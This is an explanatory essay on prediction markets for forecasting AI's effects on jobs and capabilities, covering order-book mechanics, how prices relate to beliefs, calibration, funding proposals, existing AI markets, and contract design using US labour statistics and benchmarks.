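# Prediction markets on the effects of AI, and how liquidity and incentives shape their forecasts

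## How trading produces a forecast

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event. The standard contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price stays between $0 and $1. People commonly read that price as a forecast, with 62 cents meaning a 62% chance. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) describes organised betting on American elections in New York from the 1880s to the 1940s. The 2024 presidential race drew roughly $3.6 billion of trading on Polymarket, a blockchain-based exchange, and more than $250 million on Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange. Some economists and traders now want similar markets on what AI systems will be able to do and how they will change employment and output.

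The case for using markets to forecast usually starts with *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), which argues that useful knowledge is scattered among many people and that prices let them act on it without anyone collecting it. When tin becomes scarce, for example, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why it is scarce.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if the official US count of employed software developers is lower for 2027 than for 2026. The exchange specifies the statistic in advance. Once the figures are out, it decides under its written rules whether the event happened, which is called settlement, and pays the holders if it did. Suppose the contract trades at 62 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 62% expects to get back 62 cents and has no reason to trade. Someone who thinks it is 70% expects to make 8 cents per contract, and so buys. Buying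 uses up the cheapest offers, so the price rises and the expected profit on the next contract shrinks, reaching zero at 70 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% has the same incentive to sell, which pushes the price down.

A trader can bet against the event without first owning the contract by buying an opposite contract, which pays $1 if the count does not fall. Exactly one of the two contracts will pay, so their prices should add up to $1. If one trader buys the original contract at 62 cents and another buys the opposite at 38 cents, together they put up the dollar that one of them will later collect.

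### Filling an order

Kalshi and Polymarket match these people through an order book, which is the list of standing offers to buy and sell a contract, with price and size. The main alternative is an automated market maker, a formula that quotes a price for any trade, but the prediction markets with real volume use order books, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes. A small book for the developer contract might look like this:

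| Buyers offer | Contracts wanted | Sellers ask | Contracts for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61¢ | 250 | 63¢ | 200 |
| 60¢ | 200 | 64¢ | 150 |
| 58¢ | 400 | 66¢ | 300 |
| 55¢ | 600 | 70¢ | 500 |

In this order book, the highest price a buyer offers is 61 cents and the lowest price a seller will accept is 63 cents. The 2-cent gap between them is the spread. Polymarket displays the midpoint, 62 cents, as a probability of 62%, even though nobody in the book will trade at that price. If the spread is wider than 10 cents, Polymarket displays the price of the last trade instead.

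Now the trader who believes 70% sends in an order for 500 contracts, to fill at once. It runs through the sellers from the cheapest up:

200 × $0.63 = $126  
150 × $0.64 = $96  
150 × $0.66 = $99

The total is $321, or 64.2 cents a contract. The trader believes the probability is 70%, which values the 500 contracts at $350, and so expects to make $29. If all 500 had been available at 62 cents, the expected profit would have been $40. Half the spread accounts for $5 of the $11 difference, and the other $6 was lost because the order pushed the price up as it filled. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) call this second cost liquidity loss in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* In their formula, a trader's expected profit is the number of contracts times the gap between the true probability and the price, minus the liquidity loss. A trader whose forecast is right can therefore still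 expect no profit if that loss is large enough.

After the trade, the lowest offer to sell is 66 cents, the highest offer to buy is still 61, and the displayed probability has risen from 62% to 63.5%. The trader can profitably buy the remaining 150 contracts at 66 cents, but not the ones at 70. After buying those 150, the trader has spent $420 in total, the midpoint is 65.5 cents, and the spread has widened to 9 cents. The price therefore moves toward the trader's belief but doesn't reach it unless this trader or someone else posts higher offers to buy.

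Depth is the amount a person can trade near the current price before the price moves. A buyer in the original book could get 200 contracts at the best price and 350 within a cent of it. Depth can be very different on the two sides. In an example in Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, a trader could sell 75,000 contracts at 71 cents but buy only 5,010 at 74. Liquidity is the broader term for how easily and cheaply someone can trade large amounts, and a liquid market has a small spread and large depth. The developer contract is not very liquid, because a few hundred dollars moved the forecast by more than three points.

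Real order books are often thin as well. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, examined 600 Polymarket markets in early 2026 and found a median spread of about 2 cents, or 4% of the price, for contracts near 50 cents, and about 18% of the price for contracts under 10 cents. The equivalent figure for heavily traded US shares is below 0.2%. In the median market, only about 14% of the contracts on offer across the ten nearest price levels were at the best price, so anyone with a large order has to accept worse prices for part of it. More than four-fifths of these markets were about cryptocurrency or sport, and order books for questions that take longer to resolve could look rather different.

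Volume is the total amount traded over a period. The order for 500 contracts added 500 contracts to the day's volume, or $321 counted in the buyer's cash, and left the book with less depth. High volume and good liquidity tend to go together because busy markets attract people willing to post offers, but the link is loose. Dubach estimates that a market with twice the volume has only about a third more depth, after allowing for the market's age, price level and subject.

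Reported volume can also overstate how much real trading takes place. Paradigm's *Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted* (2025) showed that many dashboards had been reporting about twice the true figure for Polymarket, because the blockchain records each trade once from each side and the dashboards added the two records together. (Paradigm is an investor in Kalshi, Polymarket's competitor, though anyone can check the accounting.) Beyoud (2025), in *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds*, reported an estimate by Columbia University researchers that wash trading, in which linked accounts buy and sell to each other, made up an average of 25% of Polymarket's trading over three years. The share fell from around 60% in December 2024 to around 5% the following May. Wash trades would raise the developer contract's volume without making it easier for an outsider to buy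 500 contracts.

### When a price is a probability

Traders in a prediction market trade because their beliefs differ. Polymarket tells its users that a price "directly represents the market's belief", but the market has no single belief, so interpreting a price requires knowing how it relates to the spread of opinion among traders. The economist Charles Manski pointed out that enthusiasts for prediction markets had never worked this out.

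Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, supplied an answer for traders who care only about expected profit. Such a trader puts an entire budget on whichever side looks cheap, however slight the advantage. At a price of 62 cents, a dollar buys 1.61 developer contracts or 2.63 of the opposite contract. Every contract needs someone on the other side, so the market balances only when 62% of the money backs the event and 38% opposes it. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, a price of 62 cents therefore means that 62% of traders put the chance above 62%. It does not reveal how far above, or how far below the rest are. The average belief could be as low as the first figure here or as high as the second:

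0.62 × 62% + 0.38 × 0% = 38%  
0.62 × 100% + 0.38 × 62% = 86%

In the first case, the buyers think the event is only slightly more likely than the price implies, and the sellers think it is impossible. In the second, the buyers are certain it will happen, and the sellers think it is only slightly less likely than the price implies. For any price π, the average belief can lie between π² and 2π − π². This range is widest at 50 cents, where it runs from 25% to 75%. If real traders resembled Manski's, this would be a serious problem for using prices as forecasts.

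The reply from Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, goes after the betting of entire budgets. They gave their traders logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person whether it starts from $1,000 or $1 million. A trader like that bets more as the apparent advantage grows, but never risks everything short of certainty. With wealth y and belief q, the number of contracts the trader buys at price π is

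y(q − π) / (π(1 − π)),

and a negative number means selling. Purchases and sales must cancel out across all traders. Since π(1 − π) is the same for everyone, it drops out, and the price that remains is the average belief with each trader weighted by wealth.

Suppose that only two people trade the developer contract. One has $1,000 and believes 80%; the other has $3,000 and believes 40%. The price is

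($1,000 × 80% + $3,000 × 40%) / $4,000 = 50%.

Under the formula, the first trader buys 1,000 × 0.30 / 0.25 = 1,200 contracts at 50 cents and the second sells 3,000 × 0.10 / 0.25 = 1,200, so each has $600 at stake. The market therefore clears at 50 cents, although neither trader thinks the chance is 50%.

If the same two people had the attitude to risk that Manski assumes, the price would drop to 40 cents, making the forecast ten points lower even though their beliefs and money had not changed. The optimist would spend the full $1,000 on 2,500 contracts. The other trader, who is indifferent between the two sides at 40 cents, would put up $1,500 to supply them.

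How much this matters in practice depends on how people bet, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz seem to have the stronger case here. Few people stake all they have on a small advantage. When they simulated markets with more typical levels of caution, prices between 20 and 80 cents were generally very close to the average belief, with larger gaps near zero and a dollar. They also applied their analysis to the 2004 US presidential election. On its eve, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while polls showed that about 62% of the public thought him the likelier winner. If traders thought like the public, the average belief consistent with both figures was between 54% and 59%, depending on the attitude to risk and the shape of the distribution of beliefs. In a postscript, Manski accepted the result for logarithmic utility but maintained his more general point that price depends on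 beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk together. The average belief weighted by dollars has since become a standard benchmark, which Crane and Strumpf also use.

AI contracts in particular call for some caution. Wolfers and Zitzewitz acknowledge that their reassuring result may fail when opinion splits into two widely separated groups, as it may well do on AI and jobs. Their model also assumes that nobody trades to offset a loss elsewhere. A software developer might reasonably pay 65 cents for the contract while believing the probability is 60%, because it would pay out just when work was hard to find. Enough such buyers would keep the price above anyone's actual estimate of the probability. The simple weighted average also assumes that traders start without positions; *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) derives a correction for contracts they already hold.

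The quality of an average of beliefs depends on the quality of the beliefs. Weighting by wealth helps if good forecasters have grown richer than bad ones, which is plausible in a market that has run for years but less so in a new one.

### Checking prices against outcomes

Whatever a price measures in theory, one can compare it with what happened. A single contract is almost no use for this. If the developer count falls, a price of 62 cents was not thereby right, and if the count rises it was not wrong. With many settled contracts one can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Take 50 contracts that all traded at 70 cents:

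If 35 of 50 contracts priced at about 70% paid out, the rate was 70% and the prices were well calibrated. If only 28 paid out, the rate was 56% and the prices were too high.

Calibration on an exchange varies with a contract's subject and how close it is to expiry. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) used 23 million trades in Kalshi's sports contracts and found that prices were almost perfectly calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but clearly miscalibrated as expiry approached. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that political prices on Kalshi and Polymarket tend to be too close to 50%, so a contract at 70 cents pays out more than 70% of the time. An exchange's good record on football is therefore weak evidence that its prices on software jobs are well calibrated.

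The other common measure is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For the developer contract at 62 cents:

The count falls: (0.62 − 1)² = 0.14  
The count does not fall: (0.62 − 0)² = 0.38

A forecaster's Brier score is the average over many forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. On a single forecast, the trader who believed 70% would score 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it didn't. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for both rain and no rain, so the scores in that paper are twice as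 large as those here.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42 on Brier's scale, but would not have helped anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella on a given day. The actual forecasts, which varied with the weather, scored a better 0.19.

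## The proposal to fund markets on AI, and the markets that exist

Contracts on employment in a single occupation, like the software-developer example, barely exist, so nobody can yet check their accuracy. Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, a 2026 essay in an economics newsletter, proposes that AI companies, large technology firms and philanthropic donors pay to create them. The contracts would cover jobs and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead, settling on official US statistics. Other contracts would cover AI capabilities, such as scores on a hard benchmark. If prices showed that traders expected capabilities to improve greatly but employment to barely change, that would suggest they expected businesses to adopt AI slowly.

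The argument for funding markets on AI is roughly that experts disagree enormously about what AI will do to the economy, and hardly anyone has a financial reason to work out the details, such as which jobs will shrink and when. Students, firms and governments have to make decisions that depend on those details. A market could reward people for working them out, but a market with few traders tends to stay that way because new traders find bad prices and leave. Somebody therefore has to pay to get it started, and the natural candidates are the organisations with the most money and the most use for the answer.

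### How much the experts disagree

The essay's main evidence of disagreement is a Forecasting Research Institute survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Its respondents were 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusual accuracy, and 401 members of the public. The first two groups make up the 121 experts who took part, out of 4,866 invited. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

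Participants forecast economic growth, the labour force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) and several other measures for 2030 and 2050. They first gave forecasts that took everything into account, including their own doubts about AI. They then gave forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. These were the median forecasts for annual US growth, averaged over the five years before each date:

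| Group | 2030, everything considered | 2050, everything considered | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

For 2030 the groups agree almost exactly, and at a figure close to the present growth rate. The large disagreements are within each group, and about what happens if AI progress is rapid. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for labour force participation in 2050 under rapid progress, the middle 80% of the distribution ran from about 45% to 65%. The current rate is about 62%, so this range covers everything from a slight rise to tens of millions of people leaving the workforce. (It combines differences between economists with each economist's own uncertainty.)

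So the premise holds, but disagreement is widest about 2050, and the proposed contracts run for five years at most. A contract on whether participation will be below 61% in 2030 would mostly bring together people with similar expectations. Contracts on more extreme outcomes, such as participation below 55%, would probably better separate people who expect an upheaval from people who don't.

Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' long-run disagreement came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI will progress. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite. If the survey is right, contracts on benchmark scores could settle only the smaller part of the dispute, and the labour contracts are most worth funding.

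### Whether anyone is paid to work out the details

The survey paid experts $100 an hour for five to ten hours, superforecasters $60 an hour, and members of the public a flat $30 or $40. The best written explanations also won prizes of $100 to $500. No money depended on whether a forecast proved right, which is Empiricrafting's main complaint about the survey. People paid by the hour may still try hard, but they have little reason to spend a week researching a narrow question such as the prospects of bookkeepers.

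The survey's results on occupations suggest that they hadn't. Each participant saw 10 of 43 broad occupational groups, ranked them by expected job growth to 2030, and marked which would grow and which would shrink. Official US statistics are much more detailed, distinguishing about 830 occupations. The economists expected clerks and machine operators to lose jobs, and health and personal care workers to gain them. These answers showed no statistically detectable change when participants assumed rapid AI progress, although the samples were small. They also had no visible relationship to a well-known measure of how much of each occupation's work language models could speed up. It seems more likely that the respondents had no detailed view than that they expected exposed occupations to grow anyway, though such growth is possible.

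Others are also trying to forecast the effects of AI in detail, though the incentives to do so are weak. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a tournament on AI and jobs with $35,000 in prizes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who will give forecasts over three years.

### Why a good price is hard to fund

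Anyone can read a market price without paying for it, and one person's use of it doesn't reduce anyone else's. Economists call this a public good, and private buyers tend to fund too little of it. A trader who researches software employment for a month can earn only what other traders lose, no matter how much the forecast is worth to students. The trader in the earlier order-book example expected to make $29, which is too little to justify a month's research.

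Sponsors have a similar problem. Suppose a liquid market on developer jobs costs $500,000 a year to maintain and is worth $100,000 a year to each of 20 organisations. Together they would gain $2 million a year, but none would pay for it alone, and each would prefer to let the others pay. A company that valued the forecast at $600,000 would fund it, but would stop adding money once it no longer benefited from adding more, even if other readers would. Or it might commission a private forecast that its competitors couldn't see. Empiricrafting is probably right that AI companies have the budget and a strong interest in the answer, but that is not quite enough to make them pay for a public forecast.

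Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, suggests other sources of money in Free Systems' *Building the truth machine*. Hall thinks the most natural one is the exchanges' revenue from sports betting. Kalshi and Polymarket both describe themselves as "truth machines", and spending some of that revenue on political and policy questions would help distinguish them from ordinary sports-betting companies. This seems a real incentive, but an exchange that pays for its reputation has reason to choose questions that impress journalists and regulators, which may not include a five-year contract on bookkeeping jobs.

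Hall also names IARPA, a US intelligence research agency that has paid for forecasting tournaments, and philanthropic funders such as Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Futures. These funders are better suited than a company to paying for a public good because they don't need to capture the benefit themselves. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the survey by Karger and colleagues, so at least one large donor already buys forecasts of AI's economic effects. For the proposal to work, donors would have to prefer a market to another survey.

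Empiricrafting acknowledges that how much money it would take is unknown. Hall's work on political contracts gives some idea of how much liquidity most markets lack. For most of the contracts listed on Kalshi and Polymarket, the spread is more than 20% of the price. Hall and Elliot Paschal estimated what it would cost to move each price by 5 cents, and judged this cost high enough for news organisations to report the price in only 1.3% of the markets. Hall adds that some markets may be thin because the price is already about right and nobody sees a profit in trading. Funding those markets would add liquidity without improving their forecasts.

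### What people trade now

The largest regular AI markets are about which company is ahead. Every month Polymarket lists a contract on which company will have the "best AI model", meaning the one at the top of Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes on their answers. The figures in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) add up to about $202 million of trading on these contracts from August 2025 to October 2026. Kalshi's equivalent, in which each contract names a particular model, drew about $12 million. Polymarket's volume fell from a peak of $36.3 million for the December 2025 contract to $4.2 million for October 2026.

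The lead can change quickly. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reports that in December 2025, Polymarket gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March and a 65% chance at the end of June. Anthropic won both times. Two misses are far too few to judge calibration, but they suggest that a company choosing an AI supplier for several years shouldn't rely heavily on these prices.

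The Information reported in late 2025 that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million, but smaller markets can be very thin. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) described a Kalshi contract in August 2026 on which company would lead a coding benchmark at the end of the year. Nobody was bidding for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu. Anthropic traded near 60 cents, while a panel of eight experts put its chances at 35%.

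Another example is Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a set of contracts on the company's value when it first sells shares to the public. In early November 2026, it showed a 7% chance of a valuation between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion. The highest bid for that contract was 3.2 cents, and the lowest asking price was 11.1 cents.

Questions about what AI systems will be able to do get much less attention than the monthly race. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* covers a set of Polymarket contracts with $38 of trading in a day in June 2026. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* shows 504 traders in a market on whether OpenAI will announce artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system as capable as a person. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet, includes economic questions alongside these in two lists, *AI*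 and *Jobs & Economy*. The table compares total volumes. The first figure is for a settled market, the Anthropic figure is from November 2026, and the rest are from June 2026.

| Question | Volume | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Which company has the best AI model at the end of December 2025? | $36.3 million | DeFi Rate |
| Which is the best AI at the end of 2026? | $5.2 million | Solflare |
| When will OpenAI achieve AGI? | $810,000 | Solflare |
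| How high will US unemployment get in 2026? | $647,000 | Solflare |
| What will Anthropic be worth when it goes public? | $319,000 | Polymarket |
| Will any model reach a given Arena score in 2026? | $95,000 | Accrue |
| Will OpenAI announce AGI by the end of 2026? | $78,000 | Struct |
| Will US productivity growth exceed 3% in any quarter of 2026? | $51,000 | Solflare |

The market on one month's race between AI companies had about 700 times as much trading as the market on productivity, arguably the most important economic question about AI.

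A Kalshi market on whether technology layoffs would be higher in 2026 than in 2025 may be a large exception. Finance Magnates' *A Tech Layoff 'Fear Gauge'* reported in April 2026 that traders had put more than $30 million into it, but Kalshi had shown only $937,174 for the same question in March. At its reported growth rate of 20% a week, the market would have needed about 19 weeks to grow from the lower figure to the higher one. Either trading grew much faster than that, or the two figures measure different things. If the higher figure is right, a question about jobs can attract a lot of money when it is simple, topical and settles within about a year.

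Kalshi has also offered a market that comes close to forecasting AI's effect on jobs directly. Traders Union's *Kalshi traders price higher U.S. unemployment risk* described a contract on whether AI would be the top reason for US job cuts in May, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Traders put the chance at 78%. But a contract like this depends on the reasons employers give for layoffs, and they may cite AI because it makes them look better than weak sales would.

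Estimates of the total volume of AI markets vary widely. An analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket up to early March 2026, published in the magazine Asterisk (2026), counted "some dozens" of AI markets with $25 million in volume. Yet by DeFi Rate's figures, Polymarket's monthly best-model contracts alone drew about $110 million between August 2025 and February 2026. Double counting could explain a twofold difference, but this one is more than fourfold. The Asterisk analysis excluded whole categories of market and used AI tools to sort the rest by usefulness, so it probably left out many of these contracts. Struct's *Ai Markets* gave a much higher total of $563 million in April 2026 for everything that Polymarket labels as AI. People therefore trade a good deal on who is ahead in AI, but very little on how AI will affect the economy.

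Asterisk judged the AI markets too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation. Its examples were Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI, which end too soon to inform a decision and depend on a popularity vote. That seems fair for contracts on the best AI, but a little harsh for AI markets in general. When the US government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* used a Polymarket contract to judge the damage. The market's probability that Anthropic would reach a valuation of $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. Anthropic had no public share price at the time, so readers could not easily have found this information elsewhere.

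Better markets seem unlikely to appear by themselves. Asterisk found that total monthly volume in the markets it considered useful, across all subjects, peaked around the 2024 US election and has not grown since. The median volume of such a market fell from $81,000 to $42,000. Sports gamblers have so far not moved on to policy questions in large numbers, which supports Empiricrafting's claim that somebody has to pay.

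### Would paid-for forecasts add anything?

A trader who commented on the Empiricrafting essay worried that a few big sponsors with similar views could produce a market with a tight spread and high volume that aggregates no new information. The worry has some merit, because if everyone with money in a market thinks alike, the price reflects only their shared opinion.

But sponsors don't have to trade. Empiricrafting prefers that the sponsor pay other people to post good offers, and those people set the price with their own capital at risk. The worry applies more directly when the sponsor puts its own money on both sides of the market, though an outsider who disagrees with the sponsor can still profit by trading against it. A subtler problem is that sponsors choose the questions. AI companies might be more willing to fund contracts on benchmark scores than contracts on the jobs their products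 eliminate.

The more serious doubt is whether better forecasts would lead to better decisions. An essay in Asterisk argues that forecasts have too few users. It is by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who built Google's current internal prediction market and now runs a company that sells AI forecasting, and so has a commercial interest in the weaknesses of markets. When Kalshi opened in 2021, it listed weekly contracts on Covid cases and vaccinations, much as academics had recommended. They averaged $8,000 in volume, and no hospital system or public health agency seems to have adopted them. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one contract on German case numbers was trading at 3%, and it later paid out.

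The Covid markets are an imperfect test of the proposal, because they were so thin that sensible officials would ignore them, and sponsorship is supposed to fix thin trading. Metaculus is a bigger problem for the proposal. According to Asterisk, it has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with very little effect on institutions. It is unclear whether more money in the market would have changed that.

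This objection applies to some of Empiricrafting's examples more than others. A student choosing a career mostly wants to know whether the jobs will be there, and doesn't much care whether AI is responsible if they aren't. Individuals sometimes act on forecasts. The Asterisk essay's writer cancelled a trip in February 2020 after reading about Covid on Metaculus. Governments need more information than a price provides. Contracts for one, two and five years ahead might show whether traders expect lost bookkeeping jobs to come back, which matters for deciding how long to extend unemployment benefits. They would not show whether a retraining programme would work, and they could help show what former bookkeepers should train for only if the occupations they might move into also had liquid contracts. A cautious sponsor might therefore look for a user before paying for a market, such as a training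 agency willing to say in advance what price would lead it to open or close a course.

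## Writing AI questions that a market can settle

A training agency that promises to act on a price needs a contract that settles without argument, on something close to what the agency cares about. Empiricrafting offers four tests of a good contract: anyone can check the outcome, the data will keep appearing and be measured in the same way until the contract settles, the quantity is too large for a trader to move, and enough people care about the question to trade on it. A contract on whether AI will have "caused" sales of Cheerios to double by 2030 fails the first test because nobody can observe the cause. A trader with a few million dollars could also plausibly distort the sales of one cereal. The four tests don't cover whether the answer is useful to anyone, and some popular AI contracts fail on that point.

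### A contract on accountants

For jobs, the essay suggests settling contracts on the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey (OEWS), in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates employment and pay for about 830 occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts the number of accountants and auditors at 1,449,500 in May 2025. A full contract on that number might look like this:

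| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the OEWS estimate of US employment of accountants and auditors for May 2028 be below 1,400,000? |
| Source | The Bureau's national table, occupation code 13-2011, as the 2018 classification defines it |
| Release | Probably spring 2029. The exchange uses the first figure the Bureau publishes and ignores later revisions |
| Payment | $1 if the figure is below 1,400,000. Nothing if it is exactly 1,400,000 or more |
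| If the codes change | The exchange uses the official table matching new codes to old ones. If accountants now appear in several occupations, it adds them up. If the Bureau has merged them with another occupation, it counts them at their share of the combined total in the last estimates under the old codes |
| If there is no figure by 31 December 2029 | The exchange takes the last OEWS estimate and changes it by the same percentage as the government's household survey count of accountants between that year and 2028 |

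The rule on codes is needed because the government is revising its list of occupations. The final list is due in 2027, and agencies are due to start using it in 2028, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision*. The exchange could therefore publish its exact calculation in 2027, before anyone knows the count. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which collects forecasts on similar questions without a market, already has a simpler rule. Its questions are settled by the 2025 classifications, and later data is mapped back to them if necessary, though the published summary does not explain how to divide a merged occupation.

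The deadline is also set late to allow for delays in publication. The Bureau usually publishes in late March or early April, but after the federal shutdown of late 2025 it did not release the May 2025 estimates until 15 May 2026. A market with a deadline of 30 April would have had to settle without them.

This contract is hard to manipulate. Hiring 10,000 more accountants to raise the count would cost about $950 million a year at the average salary of $94,750. Some of the 830 occupations would be easier to manipulate. The Bureau counts only 790 industrial-organizational psychologists, so a single large employer could change that number noticeably. Attracting interest in the accountant contract is a bigger problem, because few people follow the number of accountants. Empiricrafting concedes that even unemployment contracts have so far failed to attract enough traders.

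### Whether the survey is stable enough

Empiricrafting calls the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational data (OEWS) "highly stable", but the Bureau says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it "does not encourage the use of OEWS data for time-series analysis". The survey's main purpose is to compare occupations, places and industries at a single point in time.

The way the Bureau collects the data is part of the problem. It surveys one panel of employers each May and another each November, and combines six panels, covering three years, into each set of estimates. It then adjusts the older panels to current total employment, assuming that the mix of occupations within an industry changes slowly. If AI changes the mix quickly, the published figure becomes something like a three-year moving average.

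The accountants contract shows how much this could matter. Its six panels run from November 2025 to May 2028, so employers in three of them were reporting on dates that had passed by December 2026. Suppose the number of accountants holds steady until November 2027, and employers then replace a fifth of them with other staff before the following May. Only the last panel picks up the change. If all six count equally, the estimate is roughly

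1,449,500 × (1 − 0.20/6) ≈ 1,401,000.

The true number would be about 1,160,000, and the contract would pay nothing. This is an extreme case, and the Bureau's actual weighting is more complicated. But some people expect AI to cause a sudden collapse in one occupation, and the survey is poor at detecting that.

Sampling error is a much smaller concern. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* gives a relative standard error of 0.4%, or about 6,000 jobs, for bookkeeping clerks, an occupation of similar size.

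Definitions and methods change as well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* merged 21 detailed occupations into broader ones in 2017, moved to new codes between 2019 and 2021, and adopted a new estimation method in 2021. A five-year contract written in 2016 would have spanned all three changes. New codes take three years to phase in, so the estimates for May 2028 and May 2029 will probably mix old and new ones. Tables that match old codes to new ones cannot make all the data comparable. In 2010 the government widened "market research analysts" to include people who create marketing campaigns and may do no market research, so the old and new counts are not comparable.

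So the Bureau will very likely publish a number, which is enough to settle a contract, but the survey is a less reliable measure of change, especially over one year. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026) compared the May 2025 estimates with the previous year's and reported that employment fell 0.2% across 18 exposed occupations, while all employment rose 0.8%. The two sets of estimates share four of their six panels. The fall may well be real, but the outcome of a contract on so small a change would depend partly on the Bureau's methods.

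Other official series are better in some respects:

- The household survey covers the self-employed, whom OEWS leaves out. An accountant who loses a job and starts a one-person practice disappears from OEWS but stays in the household count. Its figures also come out sooner. The 2025 numbers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time*, a series on bookkeeping clerks, were available by the end of January 2026. The drawback, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* explains, is that interviewers get only a brief description of each person's work, so the survey cannot distinguish as many occupations.
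- The payroll survey is monthly and very quick. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Accounting, Tax Preparation, Bookkeeping, and Payroll Services* had the February 2026 figure, 1,128,300 jobs, by 6 March. But it counts everyone in an industry, including receptionists at accounting firms, and misses accountants who work elsewhere. In 2023 only about one bookkeeping clerk in 15 worked in that industry.

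The household survey is probably the better choice for a one-year contract on a large occupation. OEWS suits contracts that cover detailed occupations over several years and set thresholds far enough from the current figure that a change of method is unlikely to decide the result.

Wage contracts need more care. *National Wages*, on the government careers site O*NET OnLine, lists accountants' median pay as $83,680 in 2025. A contract on whether it will pass $90,000 by 2028 would pay out if wages grew by 2.5% a year, which inflation alone might achieve. A contract on accountants' pay relative to that of all occupations would be more informative. Their median hourly wage is $40.23, against $24.51 for all occupations, and the contract could pay out if that ratio fell from 1.64 to below 1.55. Even then, the accountants' median would rise if firms laid off junior accountants. The Bureau also updates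 wages from older panels by assuming that an occupation's pay moves with that of a broader group, which would hide some of a fall confined to accountants.

### Benchmarks and leaderboards

For AI capabilities, Empiricrafting's suggestions include a score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle-like games, and the "coffee test" of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to enter a strange house and make a cup of coffee. The coffee test would need someone to run it and rules on whose house it is, how many attempts the robot gets and whether a person may steer it remotely. A sponsor could pay an independent laboratory to hold the test on a fixed date. Otherwise, the contract would probably settle based on a company's video.

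Questions about benchmark scores are harder to write than they look, because a benchmark can saturate, meaning it stops being informative, before the contract ends. Suppose the best system scores 60% and a contract pays $1 if any system reaches 90% within a year. If one gets there in three months, the price rises to about $1 and provides no new information for the other nine. Setting the threshold near 100% doesn't fully solve this, because some answers in the official key may be wrong. If 3% of them are, a system that answers every question correctly will score about 97%, so a contract on reaching 98% depends mostly on whether a system matches the key's errors.

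Organisers also revise benchmarks. Suppose a system answers 352 of 400 questions correctly, or 88%, and the organisers then remove 20 faulty questions, including 8 that the system had been marked correct on. Its score rises to 344 out of 380, or 90.5%, which passes a 90% threshold even though the system hasn't improved. A contract therefore has to specify the version of the benchmark, who runs the test, how many attempts count, and what tools and computing budget the system may use, since each of these can change the score.

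Arena is a 2026 example of disputed scoring. Contracts based on it are easy to settle because anyone can look up which model is on top, and plenty of people want to bet on them. But the results are hard to use. Asterisk reports that AI experts do not regard Arena as a credible measure, because it records which answers people prefer and not whether a model completed a task. A company can do well there by making its answers more pleasant to read.

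Contracts on a particular Arena score, which Polymarket lists, have a further problem. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so only the gaps between them carry information. The probability that voters prefer model A to model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)).

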